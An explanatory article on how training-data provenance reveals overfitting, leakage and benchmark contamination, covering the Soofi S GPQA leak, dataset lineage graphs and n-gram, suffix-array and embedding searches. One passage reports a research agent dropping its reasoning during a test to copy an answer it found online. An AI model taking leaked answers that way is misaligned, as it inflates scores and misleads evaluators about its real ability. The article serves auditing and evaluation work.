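# Using training-data provenance to detect overfitting, leakage and spurious correlations in deployed models

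## Provenance, leakage, overfitting and spurious correlations

Training-data provenance is the record, or the later reconstruction, of where a model's training examples came from, how people or programs changed them, and which of them lie behind a given prediction. Auditors use it to check whether a model's test score reflects its ability to do the task. A model can also score well because the test answers were in its training data, or because it learned an incidental feature of the examples that happened to correlate with the right answer. The score can be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart usually requires examining the data.

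### What a test score measures

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. To train the model, a program runs it on each example in the training set, compares its output with the correct answer (the label), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance when deciding how large to make it or when to stop training. They don't use the test set until the end of this process.

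The test works like an opinion poll. If the test items are new to the model and resemble the cases it will handle in use, the share it gets right estimates the share it will get right later. With 1,000 items and 95% correct, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.7 percentage points. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing how the model works. But the items must be new, because a program that stored its training examples in a lookup table would score 100% on them and be useless for everything else.

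That condition used to be fairly easy to meet, because developers chose their own training sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, points out that language models now train on huge crawls of the web, where benchmarks (public test sets on which developers compare models) are also posted. Whoever runs the test therefore neither knows nor controls what the model has already seen, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test.

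### Five histories behind one score

Suppose a garden-supply firm builds a phone app that labels photos of tomato leaves "blight" or "healthy", and the app gets 950 of 1,000 test photos right. Here are five possible explanations for that score.

The firm may have *overfitted* its app, which means fitting particular training examples in a way that does not carry over to new cases. A test normally exposes this, because an overfitted model does well on its training photos and badly on the test photos. The test becomes less reliable when developers use the same test set repeatedly. Suppose the firm trains 400 versions of the app, each of which would classify about 92.5% of new leaves correctly, tries them all on the test photos and ships the one with the highest score. That version will score about 95% by luck alone (if luck varies independently between versions, which is a generous assumption).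 The firm has in effect used the test photos as training examples, and the app will still classify only about 92.5% of customers' leaves correctly.

Reusing a test set can mislead, but it is rarely the best explanation for a very large gap. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) called machine-learning competitions a perfect example of the problem, because entrants submit model after model and see each one's score on the same held-out data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* later examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting when it compared the public ranking that entrants could see with a final ranking on data that the organisers used only once. In the tomato example, too, 400 attempts added only two and a half points.

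*Leakage* can do more damage. It means training a model on information that would not be available when the model is deployed or fairly tested. If the botanists who supplied the photos had sprayed each blighted plant with fungicide after diagnosing it and only then taken the picture, the app would learn to look for the bluish film the spray leaves. Customers photograph their plants before spraying, because they want the app to tell them whether to spray, so the app would miss most of the blight they show it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar real case in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), in which a study on predicting high blood pressure included patients' use of blood pressure drugs among its model's inputs.

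*Contamination* is leakage in which benchmark questions or answers, exact or reworded, are in the training data. Suppose the firm added photos from gardening websites to its training set, and these included 750 of the 1,000 test photos, with their labels. The app gets all 750 right and 80% of the other 250, so it scores 95% on the test. In use it is right 80% of the time, and its errors show no particular pattern.

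*Memorisation* means giving an output that the model would not have given without training on one particular example or a few copies of it. The contaminated app has probably memorised some examples too, but memorisation can also occur when no outside benchmark has entered the training data. Perhaps the photographer shot each plant in quick bursts, and the firm then split the photos at random, so that nearly every test photo has a near-duplicate (a copy with small surface changes) in the training set. The app learns individual plants, so it does poorly on new ones and still returns "blight" for an old one that has since recovered. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that put different observations of the same patient in both the training and the test set, although its claim was about new patients.

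The last possibility is a *spurious correlation*, a cue that occurs with the label in the training data but isn't reliably linked to it in use. The training photos show blighted leaves on a grey laboratory bench and healthy leaves growing in gardens, so the app learned to associate the grey background with blight. It now labels a healthy leaf on a grey patio table "blight" and a diseased leaf on the vine "healthy". A search for duplicates would find nothing, because every test photo is new, but the test set contains the same correlation as the training set. Something similar happened with models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from one hospital. They performed poorly on images from another because of subtle differences in how each hospital produces its images.

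These categories overlap, and researchers define them differently. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage broadly, as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from data collection, sampling or processing, so the pneumonia case counts as leakage under their definition. They sort eight types of leakage into three groups: training and test data that are not cleanly separated, inputs that the model should not have, and test sets that do not represent the cases the claim is about. They found 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that reported leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. They treat this as a lower bound, in part because most of the reviews were based only on the papers, not on their code or data.

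Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan examined this research in a case study, and every paper they reviewed that made this claim failed to reproduce because of leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

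Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, report that the field has no unified definition of contamination. Some researchers include test questions that have been translated or reworded with synonyms, and some distinguish leaks of a question's text alone from leaks of the question with its answer. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes experiments that support the wider definitions. In them, masked or noisy versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain did. An auditor who looks only for exact copies will therefore miss leaks that raise scores. *Beyond the Black Box* also notes that contamination can enter after the main training run, in the later stages that adjust a model's behaviour.

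### Answers that turn up during the test

Some leaks happen during testing rather than training. A research agent (a language model that searches the web and reads pages before it answers) can come across the benchmark while it is being tested. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one such agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of medical questions and examined its search records. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites copy widely, the agent retrieved a page giving the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. In one case, it dropped its line of reasoning and adopted the answer it found on a study-help site.

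The effect on scores is harder to measure. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, on a set of only 149 questions. They compared questions where the agent's searches returned benchmark-related pages with questions where they did not, which assumes that the two groups are about equally hard. On two of the six benchmarks, however, the agent did worse on the questions with such pages (86% against 90% on MedMCQA). Presumably it searches for longer when a question is hard, and so finds more pages of every kind. If so, the comparison understates the effect of the leaks.

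An auditor can look for traces of training leakage in the training data and the weights, and for traces of answers the agent found during the test in its search log. The tester can prevent the agent from finding answers during the test by cutting off web access, but this doesn't fix a leak that happened months earlier in training.

### Three levels of evidence

If an auditor suspects contamination in the tomato app, the weakest useful evidence is the dataset's history. The firm's records show that it copied photos from a gardening site while the test photos were on that site. A leak was therefore possible, but this doesn't show whether any test photo got past the firm's filters.

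Next, the auditor compares the test photos with the training set and finds 750 matches. This establishes that the data leaked, but not that the leak affected the app's answers, since the app might have got those 750 right anyway. Cheng and colleagues describe research that allows for cases where training and test data overlap but performance does not improve.

The most direct way for the auditor to measure the leak's causal effect is to retrain the app without the 750 photos, which lowers its score from 95% to 80%. The same idea applies to a single prediction. *Influence* is how much a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more weight, and *training data attribution* is any method that scores training examples by how much they affected a given output. Retraining a large model once for every example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate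 the effect mathematically.

People often treat evidence at the second level as if it established the third. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages of a language model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, searching some 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 4.5 seconds. In one demonstration, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and the tool found a step of the calculation verbatim in the training data. The step only works out the number of ways to choose four things from ten, so a model that had learned the general method might well write the same line. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading the matches as causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, makes a stronger claim, that matching text answers whether the model used rote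 memorisation and influence estimates answer how much an example shaped its behaviour. The cautious reading seems right, because a match shows only that the model could have copied.

Looser kinds of matching need the same care. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training examples most similar to an output in the model's representations, and states that it does not claim these examples influenced the output. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes between whether a developer used a work, whether an output resembles it, and whether it had a causal influence on the model.

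Each level supports a stronger claim than the one before, but the evidence is not necessarily more certain. Anyone can check an exact match by reading the two texts side by side, whereas an influence score is an estimate and can be inaccurate. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that on some benchmarks BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by shared keywords, beats influence-style methods at finding the training examples that support a fact, while on others it loses to them.

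### What the auditor can get at

How far up these levels an auditor can climb depends on access.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | Search the data for test items; estimate influence; retrain without suspect examples, given enough computing power | Little, apart from money and time |
| Weights only | Read off how probable the model finds each word of a test item; study its internals | A corpus to search, or a list of training examples to score |
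| Queries only | Put test items to the model, in original and altered form, and compare the answers | The weights as well, and often the word probabilities |

Without the training data, an auditor mostly has to fall back on membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour alone whether it was trained on a given example or dataset.

An auditor may have a model's training data but not its weights. Liu and colleagues' tool works from the training data and the text of an answer, without the weights. The auditor can also train a stand-in model and estimate influence on that. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well this works. A stand-in from the same architecture family (the same general design of network) approximated the real model's attribution scores well, even when it differed in size,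 but a stand-in of a different design did not, even after training to imitate the real model's outputs. A developer can therefore help an auditor who has the training data by publishing only the model's general design.

Auditing a model through queries alone is getting harder. Many contamination tests need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, and *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) notes that major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to them. Tests that don't need these probabilities either generate answers repeatedly, with early errors carrying through the rest of each answer, or probe a text at many positions, which takes many queries.

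## Tracing where the training data came from

An auditor starts by making two lists. The first list covers every dataset used to train the model, who made it, and what they made it from. The auditor traces those older datasets the same way until reaching original material, such as questions a teacher wrote or photos a botanist took. This chain of earlier datasets is the *dataset lineage*. The second list covers every test used to score the model.

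The auditor then checks whether the lists are related. The training data can derive from the test set, because somebody copied, translated or reworded it. Both sets can also draw on the same third source. If the tomato-app firm took its training photos from a gardening website, and a university built its test set from the same website, the same leaf may be in both even though neither copied the other.

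A family relationship is weak evidence by itself, but comparing a few hundred names takes little effort and helps the auditor choose where to run slower searches through the data itself. A German consortium found in July 2026 that this comparison is easy to get wrong, even with nearly complete records.

### The Soofi S incident

Soofi S is an open language model for German and English, trained by a group of German research institutes and companies on about 27 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) gives each dataset's public name, its size, how many times the model went through it and its share of the mixture. It also lists datasets that were considered and left out. Few auditors get this much detail, which by the paper's estimate would let an outsider rebuild about 99% of the mixture.

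One of the smaller sources was QA-base, a dataset of 3.3 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. The consortium meant it to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Benchmarks are often divided into named *splits*, such as "train" for practice and "test" for scoring. Training on the practice questions is common, and Droste and colleagues point to similar material in the data for two other open models, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

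GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, contains only test questions, but its single split on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open datasets, has the default label "train". The program that built QA-base chose splits by name, so it took in the GPQA test questions, including the Diamond subset on which the consortium reported scores. As a result, QA-base contained paraphrases of these questions in English and in machine-translated German.

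Nobody noticed the leak during training, although the team regularly tested saved versions of the model. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4, but the rise was gradual, with no jump when QA-base entered the mixture. Other benchmarks rose by similar amounts over the same period (MMLU-STEM gained 9.0 points and the programming test HumanEval gained 18.3). Droste and colleagues conclude that heavily diluted paraphrases inflate scores slowly, which looks just like learning on a chart. They add that they never relied on such charts to catch contamination. The 11.1-point rise doesn't measure the leak's effect, since the model was also learning science from other sources.

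By the time Soofi S launched, the consortium had already used the inflated score to measure the effect of its German-heavy data, by comparing the model's scores with those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model*, first published on July 13, listed a 9.6-point gain on GPQA-Diamond among the benefits of that data. Some of that gain probably came from training on the test questions, though nobody has established how much.

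Shortly after the release, people outside the consortium recognised the GPQA questions in QA-base. The team confirmed the problem in its code, then checked how the program had loaded each of the other benchmarks. It found the same mistake with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. Each is meant only for testing, but its only published split is labelled "train" or "validation". The consortium had not reported scores on these three, but it disclosed the problem in case other people tested Soofi S on them.

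The team made four repairs:

- It removed the GPQA results and recalculated the average scores of all the models in its comparison without them. It also withdrew a group of "held-out" tests that had included GPQA.
- It released a corrected QA-base without the items from the four benchmarks, and described the incident in the documentation of the dataset and the model.
- It stopped trusting split names. Its program now checks each dataset against a list of permitted splits, which the team drew up from the benchmarks' original publications.
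- It now screens the final training mixture for runs of words shared with any of its tests. This should catch copies more reliably than the paraphrases and translations that caused this incident.

The list of permitted splits looks like the most important fix, because somebody has to read what a benchmark's creators intended before its data can be included. Hugging Face's *smollm3 evaluation datasets* is a similarly careful list, but of tests to screen training data against, with handwritten notes on which part of each to compare. The GPQA note gives the Diamond subset and the column that holds the questions, so a misleading split label does no harm.

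None of these repairs changes the model. The weights of Soofi S still reflect the GPQA paraphrases, and a high score on any of the four benchmarks will remain hard to interpret.

Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, replied that the incident showed the open approach working, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data was public. That seems right, because outsiders would have had no dataset to read if the consortium had released only the weights, and the training charts gave no warning. But publishing data helps only if somebody reads it, and the team had the same files for longer than anyone else without spotting the questions.

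The consortium also told The Decoder that a separate evaluation by Ellamind, on test data that Ellamind had withheld, confirmed the model's results. This is some reassurance about Soofi S in general, but Ellamind is a partner in the consortium and had staff on the core team that wrote the report. A good result on other questions also doesn't show how much the leak raised the model's GPQA score.

Comparing names alone would not have identified the leak before release. GPQA would have been on both lists, but so would any benchmark with genuine practice questions in QA-base and test questions in the evaluation. The auditor would have had to check the contents of each one to find the leak.

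### Rebuilding a lineage from documentation

Most datasets have much patchier records than this. Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to reconstruct lineages from whatever documentation they could find. They studied datasets for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems. Starting from 83 popular datasets, they had a team of AI agents work backwards:

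1. The system checks that a dataset is available on Hugging Face and dates it by its upload or its accompanying paper, whichever came first.
2. One agent reads the dataset's README file for links to papers, code repositories and blog posts. Other agents fetch these and strip out the clutter.
3. Tracing agents read the collected documents and work out which datasets the makers really built on, leaving out any that they mention only as tests or comparisons. For each source, an agent records its name, how the makers used it (copying it, rewording its questions or having a stronger model write new solutions, for example), the supporting evidence, and how confident the agent is.
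4. Another agent merges these records, matches informal names to exact Hugging Face ones, and removes impossible links, such as a source released after the dataset that supposedly used it. People review the links with low confidence. The newly found sources join the queue and the process repeats, stopping at datasets that have no known sources or that date from before 2020.

The resulting graph had 430 datasets and 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets had much longer ancestries than general ones, with an average depth of 2.92 compared with 1.05, because their makers keep refining the same few collections. One dataset, OmniThought, had a depth of nine, and someone who downloads a dataset like that is unlikely to know what went into it eight steps earlier.

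A training set can contain benchmark problems because the datasets it was built from contain them. Caco-1.3M, a set of mathematics examples, has 1,672 of the 4,406 olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH benchmark, or 37.95%, although they were not included deliberately. It was built partly from DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset, which has 3,502 of the benchmark's problems, and Big-Math-RL-Verified, which has 2,554. Both include problems taken directly from Omni-MATH.

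Li and colleagues used the graph to find datasets that might contain the benchmark problems, but they had to search the text of those datasets for exact copies to get that percentage. The search would have missed reworded problems, so the real overlap could be larger. The graph shows how the problems reached Caco-1.3M, so its makers can see which two sources to clean, and anyone else who uses those sources can see the risk.

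UltraFeedback contains 811 of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, and Skywork-OR1-RL-Data contains 97% of Omni-MATH. DeepCoder-Preview-Dataset contains 89 of the 101 problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark whose maintainers keep adding new problems so that models can't have seen them. This works only if the problems are newer than the training data, so for a benchmark like this an auditor needs to know which version the developer used and when the training data was collected.

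The same method finds datasets that overlap because they share a source. Fast-Math-R1-SFT combines a dataset called OpenR1-Math-220k with another that already included it, which made 5.3% of the result redundant. A similar mistake made 46% of open-instruct-v1 redundant. These duplicates were all within the training data, so they mostly wasted effort. If someone had trained on one of the overlapping datasets and tested on the other, the duplicates would have leaked test data into training.

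Such a graph can be wrong in several ways. The agents can only find what people wrote down, so a dataset will look cleaner than it is if its makers forgot or hid a source. The agents can also invent links, and because people review only the doubtful ones, a mistake the agents were confident about may survive. If the documentation is vague about how the makers used a source, the agent may record by default that they included it directly, which can exaggerate the connection. Telling agents to ignore datasets that the documentation mentions as tests is also risky, because the graph might then omit a benchmark that somebody used for both testing and training.

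The counts can be used to check the graph, because a dataset can't inherit more problems than its sources contain. Fast-Math-R1-SFT has 214 Omni-MATH problems. Both routes that Li and colleagues list for them pass through Light-R1-SFTData, which has only 122. Either at least 92 problems arrived by an unlisted route, or the exact search missed problems in Light-R1-SFTData because they were formatted differently.

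A link also doesn't distinguish between a benchmark's training questions and its test questions. MATH and GSM8K, two of the most reused datasets in the graph, contain both, so a model descended from GSM8K may have trained only on the training questions. The Soofi team ran into this problem, and a graph of whole datasets can't resolve it.

### Leaks inside a single pipeline

Many developers collect, prepare and split a single dataset themselves. Even when the data has this short a history and every source is legitimate, preparing it can leak information from the test set into the training set.

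The simplest case, as in the tissue-image study, is when the same patient appears on both sides of the split. In 2017 Andrew Ng's group described a pneumonia detector based on 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, and reported putting a random 80% of the images in the training set. A reader asked on Twitter whether the network could memorise patients' anatomy. This was a good question, because if a patient has four X-rays and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or more than 99%. Splitting by patient instead of by image avoids the problem by keeping all of a person's X-rays together.

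This works when the auditor knows what the groups are. Kapoor and Narayanan give the less obvious example of proteins, which resemble others in their family enough to cause the same problem. They note that in many fields nobody knows all the ways the data points depend on each other, so there is no general way to rule the problem out.

Another kind of leak comes from preparing the data before splitting it. Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have a rare disease. To balance the classes, a programmer copies each of those 50 records until there are 19 of each, and then splits the data at random into training and test sets. Almost every sick patient's record in the test set will also be in the training set, which the programmer could have avoided by splitting the data before copying the records.

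Choosing a model's inputs before splitting the data causes a subtler leak. With 10,000 gene measurements and 100 patients, some genes will match the diagnosis by chance. If a researcher uses all 100 patients to pick the 20 best genes, those genes will happen to work for the test patients too, and the test results will appear to confirm the choice. Filling in missing values can also leak information if the program estimates them from training and test records together.

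A developer can also give a model information from after the event it is supposed to predict, such as the drugs in the blood pressure study. A column's description may not reveal this problem, so the auditor also needs to know when each input was recorded. For instance, a model that predicts court decisions from the text of the judgment uses a document that the court wrote after reaching its decision.

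These mistakes are common. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* keeps a list of reviews that found them. When last updated, in May 2024, it included 41 reviews from 30 fields, which identified 648 affected papers, more than twice as many as in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article. Eleven of the reviews reported training and test examples that weren't independent, ten reported preparing the two sets together, and seven reported inputs the model should not have had. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

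The rates vary widely, though. A review of legal prediction found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. The reviewers chose which fields and papers to examine, so the list can't be used to estimate a rate for science as a whole.

Peer review doesn't reliably catch the errors. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered its leak. In the civil war studies, no reader could have found the errors from the papers alone. One team filled in missing values for training and test data together. Two other papers reused a dataset with values filled in this way and inherited its leak, much as Caco-1.3M did. A fourth used proxies for the outcome as inputs.

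Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet", on which researchers answer 21 questions about why their results are free of leakage. They acknowledge that researchers could fill it in wrongly, and that checking the answers requires the code and data.

### Following individual rows

An auditor who has the code and data can automate much of the checking. ArgusEyes, a research prototype from 2022, does this for machine-learning pipelines written in Python. Tools of this kind give every row in the original tables an identifier and keep these identifiers attached to the rows as the pipeline filters, combines or splits tables. Each row of the final training and test sets then has a record of the source rows it came from.

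Suppose a hospital keeps one table of patients and another of scans, and its pipeline combines them. The finished data might include these three rows:

| Set | Source scan | Source patient |
|---|---|---|
| Training | S40 | P17 |
| Test | S41 | P17 |
| Test | S58 | P22 |

The program checks for overlap by joining the training and test records on a source identifier, which lists every pair of training and test rows that share that identifier. Joining on scans finds no overlap because each scan appears only once, but joining on patients finds patient P17 in both sets.

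Let *S*(*r*) be the set of rows from a chosen source table that were used to produce row *r*. The program reports a possible leak if *S*(*a*) ∩ *S*(*b*) is not empty for some training row *a* and test row *b*.

A person still has to choose the source table and decide what an overlap means. If the pipeline also used a table with one row per hospital, joining on that table would match nearly everything. A sensible rule from Kapoor and Narayanan is that dependence between training and test examples is a leak unless the claim is about cases that have the same dependence. A hospital that will use the model only on new scans of its existing patients may not need to worry about P17, but it can't then claim that the model works on new patients.

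This approach misses some leakage. If someone uploaded the same scan twice, the copies will have different identifiers and the join won't connect them. If the pipeline filled in missing values with an average over all patients, the training and test rows may share no source row in the record, even though the average carried information between them. To catch that, the auditor has to check whether the average was calculated before the split, and somebody has to rerun the pipeline from its original tables, which an outsider usually can't do for a commercial model.

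### What records come with a deployed model

Most outside auditors have only what a developer publishes, which is often just a total token count. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined developers' practices for 30 language models. Developers had released the training data under open licences for four models, and had published both train-test overlap figures and the methods behind them for another five. Outsiders had neither the data nor such figures for the remaining 21.

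Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. Companies must name the large public datasets they used, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data of a given type, such as text or images. They can describe smaller datasets in general terms. For data they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content.

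This is too coarse to find most leaks. QA-base was about 0.05% of one phase of Soofi S's training data, so a dataset sixty times its size could still go unnamed. Domain names don't help much either, since a site like Hugging Face hosts both training sets and tests. Lawmakers wanted the summary to be comprehensive without much technical detail, mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights rather than to find leaks.

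The Soofi case gives a rough way to compare the different kinds of record:

| Record | Would it have exposed the GPQA leak? |
|---|---|
| Total number of tokens | No |
| EU public summary | Almost certainly not, because QA-base was too small to need naming |
| List of every source with its size | Only as a suspicion, from the description of QA-base as benchmark practice questions |
| Developer's own overlap figures | Only if the search could recognise paraphrases |
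| The training data itself | Yes, and it did |

An auditor may have only a public summary of the training data. If it names a dataset already found to contain a benchmark, a leak is likely enough to justify testing the model's behaviour. If it names no such dataset, that is very weak evidence that there was no leak.

For each reported test, the auditor can also ask the developer which training sources derive from it, even indirectly, which split and version of the test those sources used, and when the developer stopped collecting data. Developers sometimes answer. While preparing *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, the researchers contacted the companies involved and obtained new information about three more models.

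## Searching the training data for test questions and model outputs

An auditor who has the training data can search it for copies of a test question to find out whether the test is still fair. The auditor can also search for training text with the same words as something the model wrote, to find out where the wording might have come from. Both searches require a program to compare a short text with a collection that may run to trillions of words.

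### Matching runs of words

The standard method uses *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. A typical search has six steps:

1. A program splits each test question into tokens, usually after removing capitals and punctuation.
2. It lists every run of, say, eight tokens and converts each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same run. Numbers are quicker to compare than text.
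3. It stores these numbers in an index that records which question each one came from.
4. It reads through the training data, hashes each run of eight tokens there, and looks the number up in the index.
5. When it finds a match, it scores the overlap, for example by the share of the question's runs that the document contains.
6. It reports every pair that scores above a threshold.

The main weakness of matching eight-word runs is that a small edit breaks many of them at once. A 20-word question has 13 such runs. Changing word 10 breaks the eight runs that contain it and leaves five. Changing words 7 and 14 leaves none, because every run includes at least one of them. The search then misses the question even though 18 of its 20 words are unchanged.

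| Length of run | Runs in a 20-word question | Left after changing word 10 | Left after changing words 7 and 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| 8 words | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| 13 words | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for shorter runs finds more edited copies, but it also matches more text by chance, since thousands of unrelated exams contain "which of the following is". Developers haven't agreed on a length. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published reports on nine well-known models and found run lengths from 10 to 20. Only one report, for Gemini 2.5, mentioned a search by meaning, and it gave no details.

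The K2 team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a large scan of this kind in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models. The team used a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, set to look for matching runs of eight tokens instead of the default five. The tool extends each match token by token and scores the overlap, weighting rare runs more than common ones. Short questions have to match more closely than long ones, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

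The team scanned its data for questions from 208 benchmarks, but deleted documents only for the 18 it reports scores on. For those 18, it found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents. Two datasets that the team had not finished cleaning added another 12,616 matches. MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the total. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents. That rate is a poor measure of how badly a benchmark leaked, because a few hundred documents can contain every question in a test of a few hundred questions.

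The team states that its scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions. This is a serious gap for K2-Horizon because about 10 trillion tokens of its training data are synthetic, and its public web data includes many pages that a model has reworded or translated. The scan found no matches for GPQA Diamond, but it might well have found none in Soofi S's training data either, where the GPQA questions were paraphrases.

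### Indexing the whole corpus

With the method above, the program has to read all the training data again whenever somebody publishes a new benchmark. An auditor who expects to run many searches can index the training data instead, usually with a *suffix array*. To build one, a program takes the text from each word onwards and sorts these pieces alphabetically. For the six words "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

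| Text from this word onwards | Position of its first word | Word before it |
|---|---|---|
| be | 6 | to |
| be or not to be | 2 | to |
| not to be | 4 | or |
| or not to be | 3 | be |
| to be | 5 | not |
| to be or not to be | 1 | (none) |

The suffix array is only the middle column, since the program can look up the text at each position. Entries that begin with the same phrase are next to each other in the list, so a search for "to be" finds the last two rows and reports positions 5 and 1. The program finds these rows by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for the 4.6 trillion training tokens of the OLMo 2 models.

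Infini-gram, the search engine that Liu and colleagues used for OLMoTrace, works this way. Its drawback is that the index takes up about six times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 44% of the size of the text by using a compressed index that biologists use to search genomes. The index keeps only one in every 32 positions, and it replaces the text with the right-hand column of the table (using single characters instead of words). That column compresses well because the same things tend to come before the same phrases, as "to" does before "be" here. The program can also work out a missing position by using the column to step backwards through the text until it reaches a stored one. This makes searches slower. Counting a short phrase takes up to 0.4 seconds, and a query of 1,000 characters takes 8 to 25 seconds depending on the corpus.

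Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, in 50 days on a single machine. To look for test items from 24 benchmarks, they took 50-character excerpts from each item and checked what share appeared in the text. They called an item "clean" if the share was below 20%, "dirty" if it was 80% or more, and "suspicious" if it was in between. Twelve of the benchmarks had non-trivial contamination, and most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer.

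Their most striking figure, contamination of up to 40% in the reading test SQuAD, is probably less worrying than it sounds. For reading tests, they searched for the passage and not the question, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The model reads the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before helps much less than having seen the answer.

### From an answer back to the training text

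When the auditor starts from a model's answer, nobody knows in advance which part of it might be a copy. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Liu and colleagues' tests, has more than 100,000 possible spans. OLMoTrace does one main lookup for each starting token instead of looking up every span. It looks up all the text from that token to the end of the answer. That text almost certainly isn't in the training data, but the lookup still finds where it would be in the sorted list, and the entry that shares the longest opening with it must be right beside that place. In the table above, for example, "to be sure" would come just after "to be or not to be", so the longest match is "to be".

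The program then discards spans that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. To pick out the interesting ones, it multiplies the relative frequencies of each span's tokens in the training data. It keeps the spans with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words, at a rate of about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span and uses BM25, the keyword formula, to rank them by how well they fit the user's prompt and the whole answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top document for relevance from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

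As explained in the first section, a match like this doesn't show that the document caused the answer. Liu and colleagues add that it isn't supporting evidence for the answer either. A web page may, for example, quote a claim word for word in order to refute it. The match may also be in an unimportant part of the answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies the same method to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The decision is presumably the shortest part, so it would have fewer matches anyway, but we can still learn very little from these matches about where the judgement came from.

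A lack of matches is also weak evidence that an answer is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Each new name interrupts the matching text, as changing word 10 did in the example above, leaving short fragments that many programs share.

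### Searching by meaning

To find a paraphrase, the auditor needs a search that doesn't depend on exact words. An *embedding model* is trained to convert texts with similar meanings into vectors (long lists of numbers) that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for vectors *a* and *b* is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The auditor embeds every test question and every training passage, then retrieves the passages closest to each question. Similar texts don't always mean the same thing, so a person or another model then has to read the retrieved passages.

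Image searches have the same two levels. *Perceptual hashing* finds copies with small surface changes. One common version shrinks an image to a grid of grey pixels, nine wide and eight high, and records whether the left pixel in each horizontally adjacent pair is brighter. This gives 64 yes-or-no values, and two copies of a photo at different sizes will differ in only a few. Cropping or mirroring the photo can change many more, so auditors also use *feature matching*, which compares the vectors that a trained image network produces.

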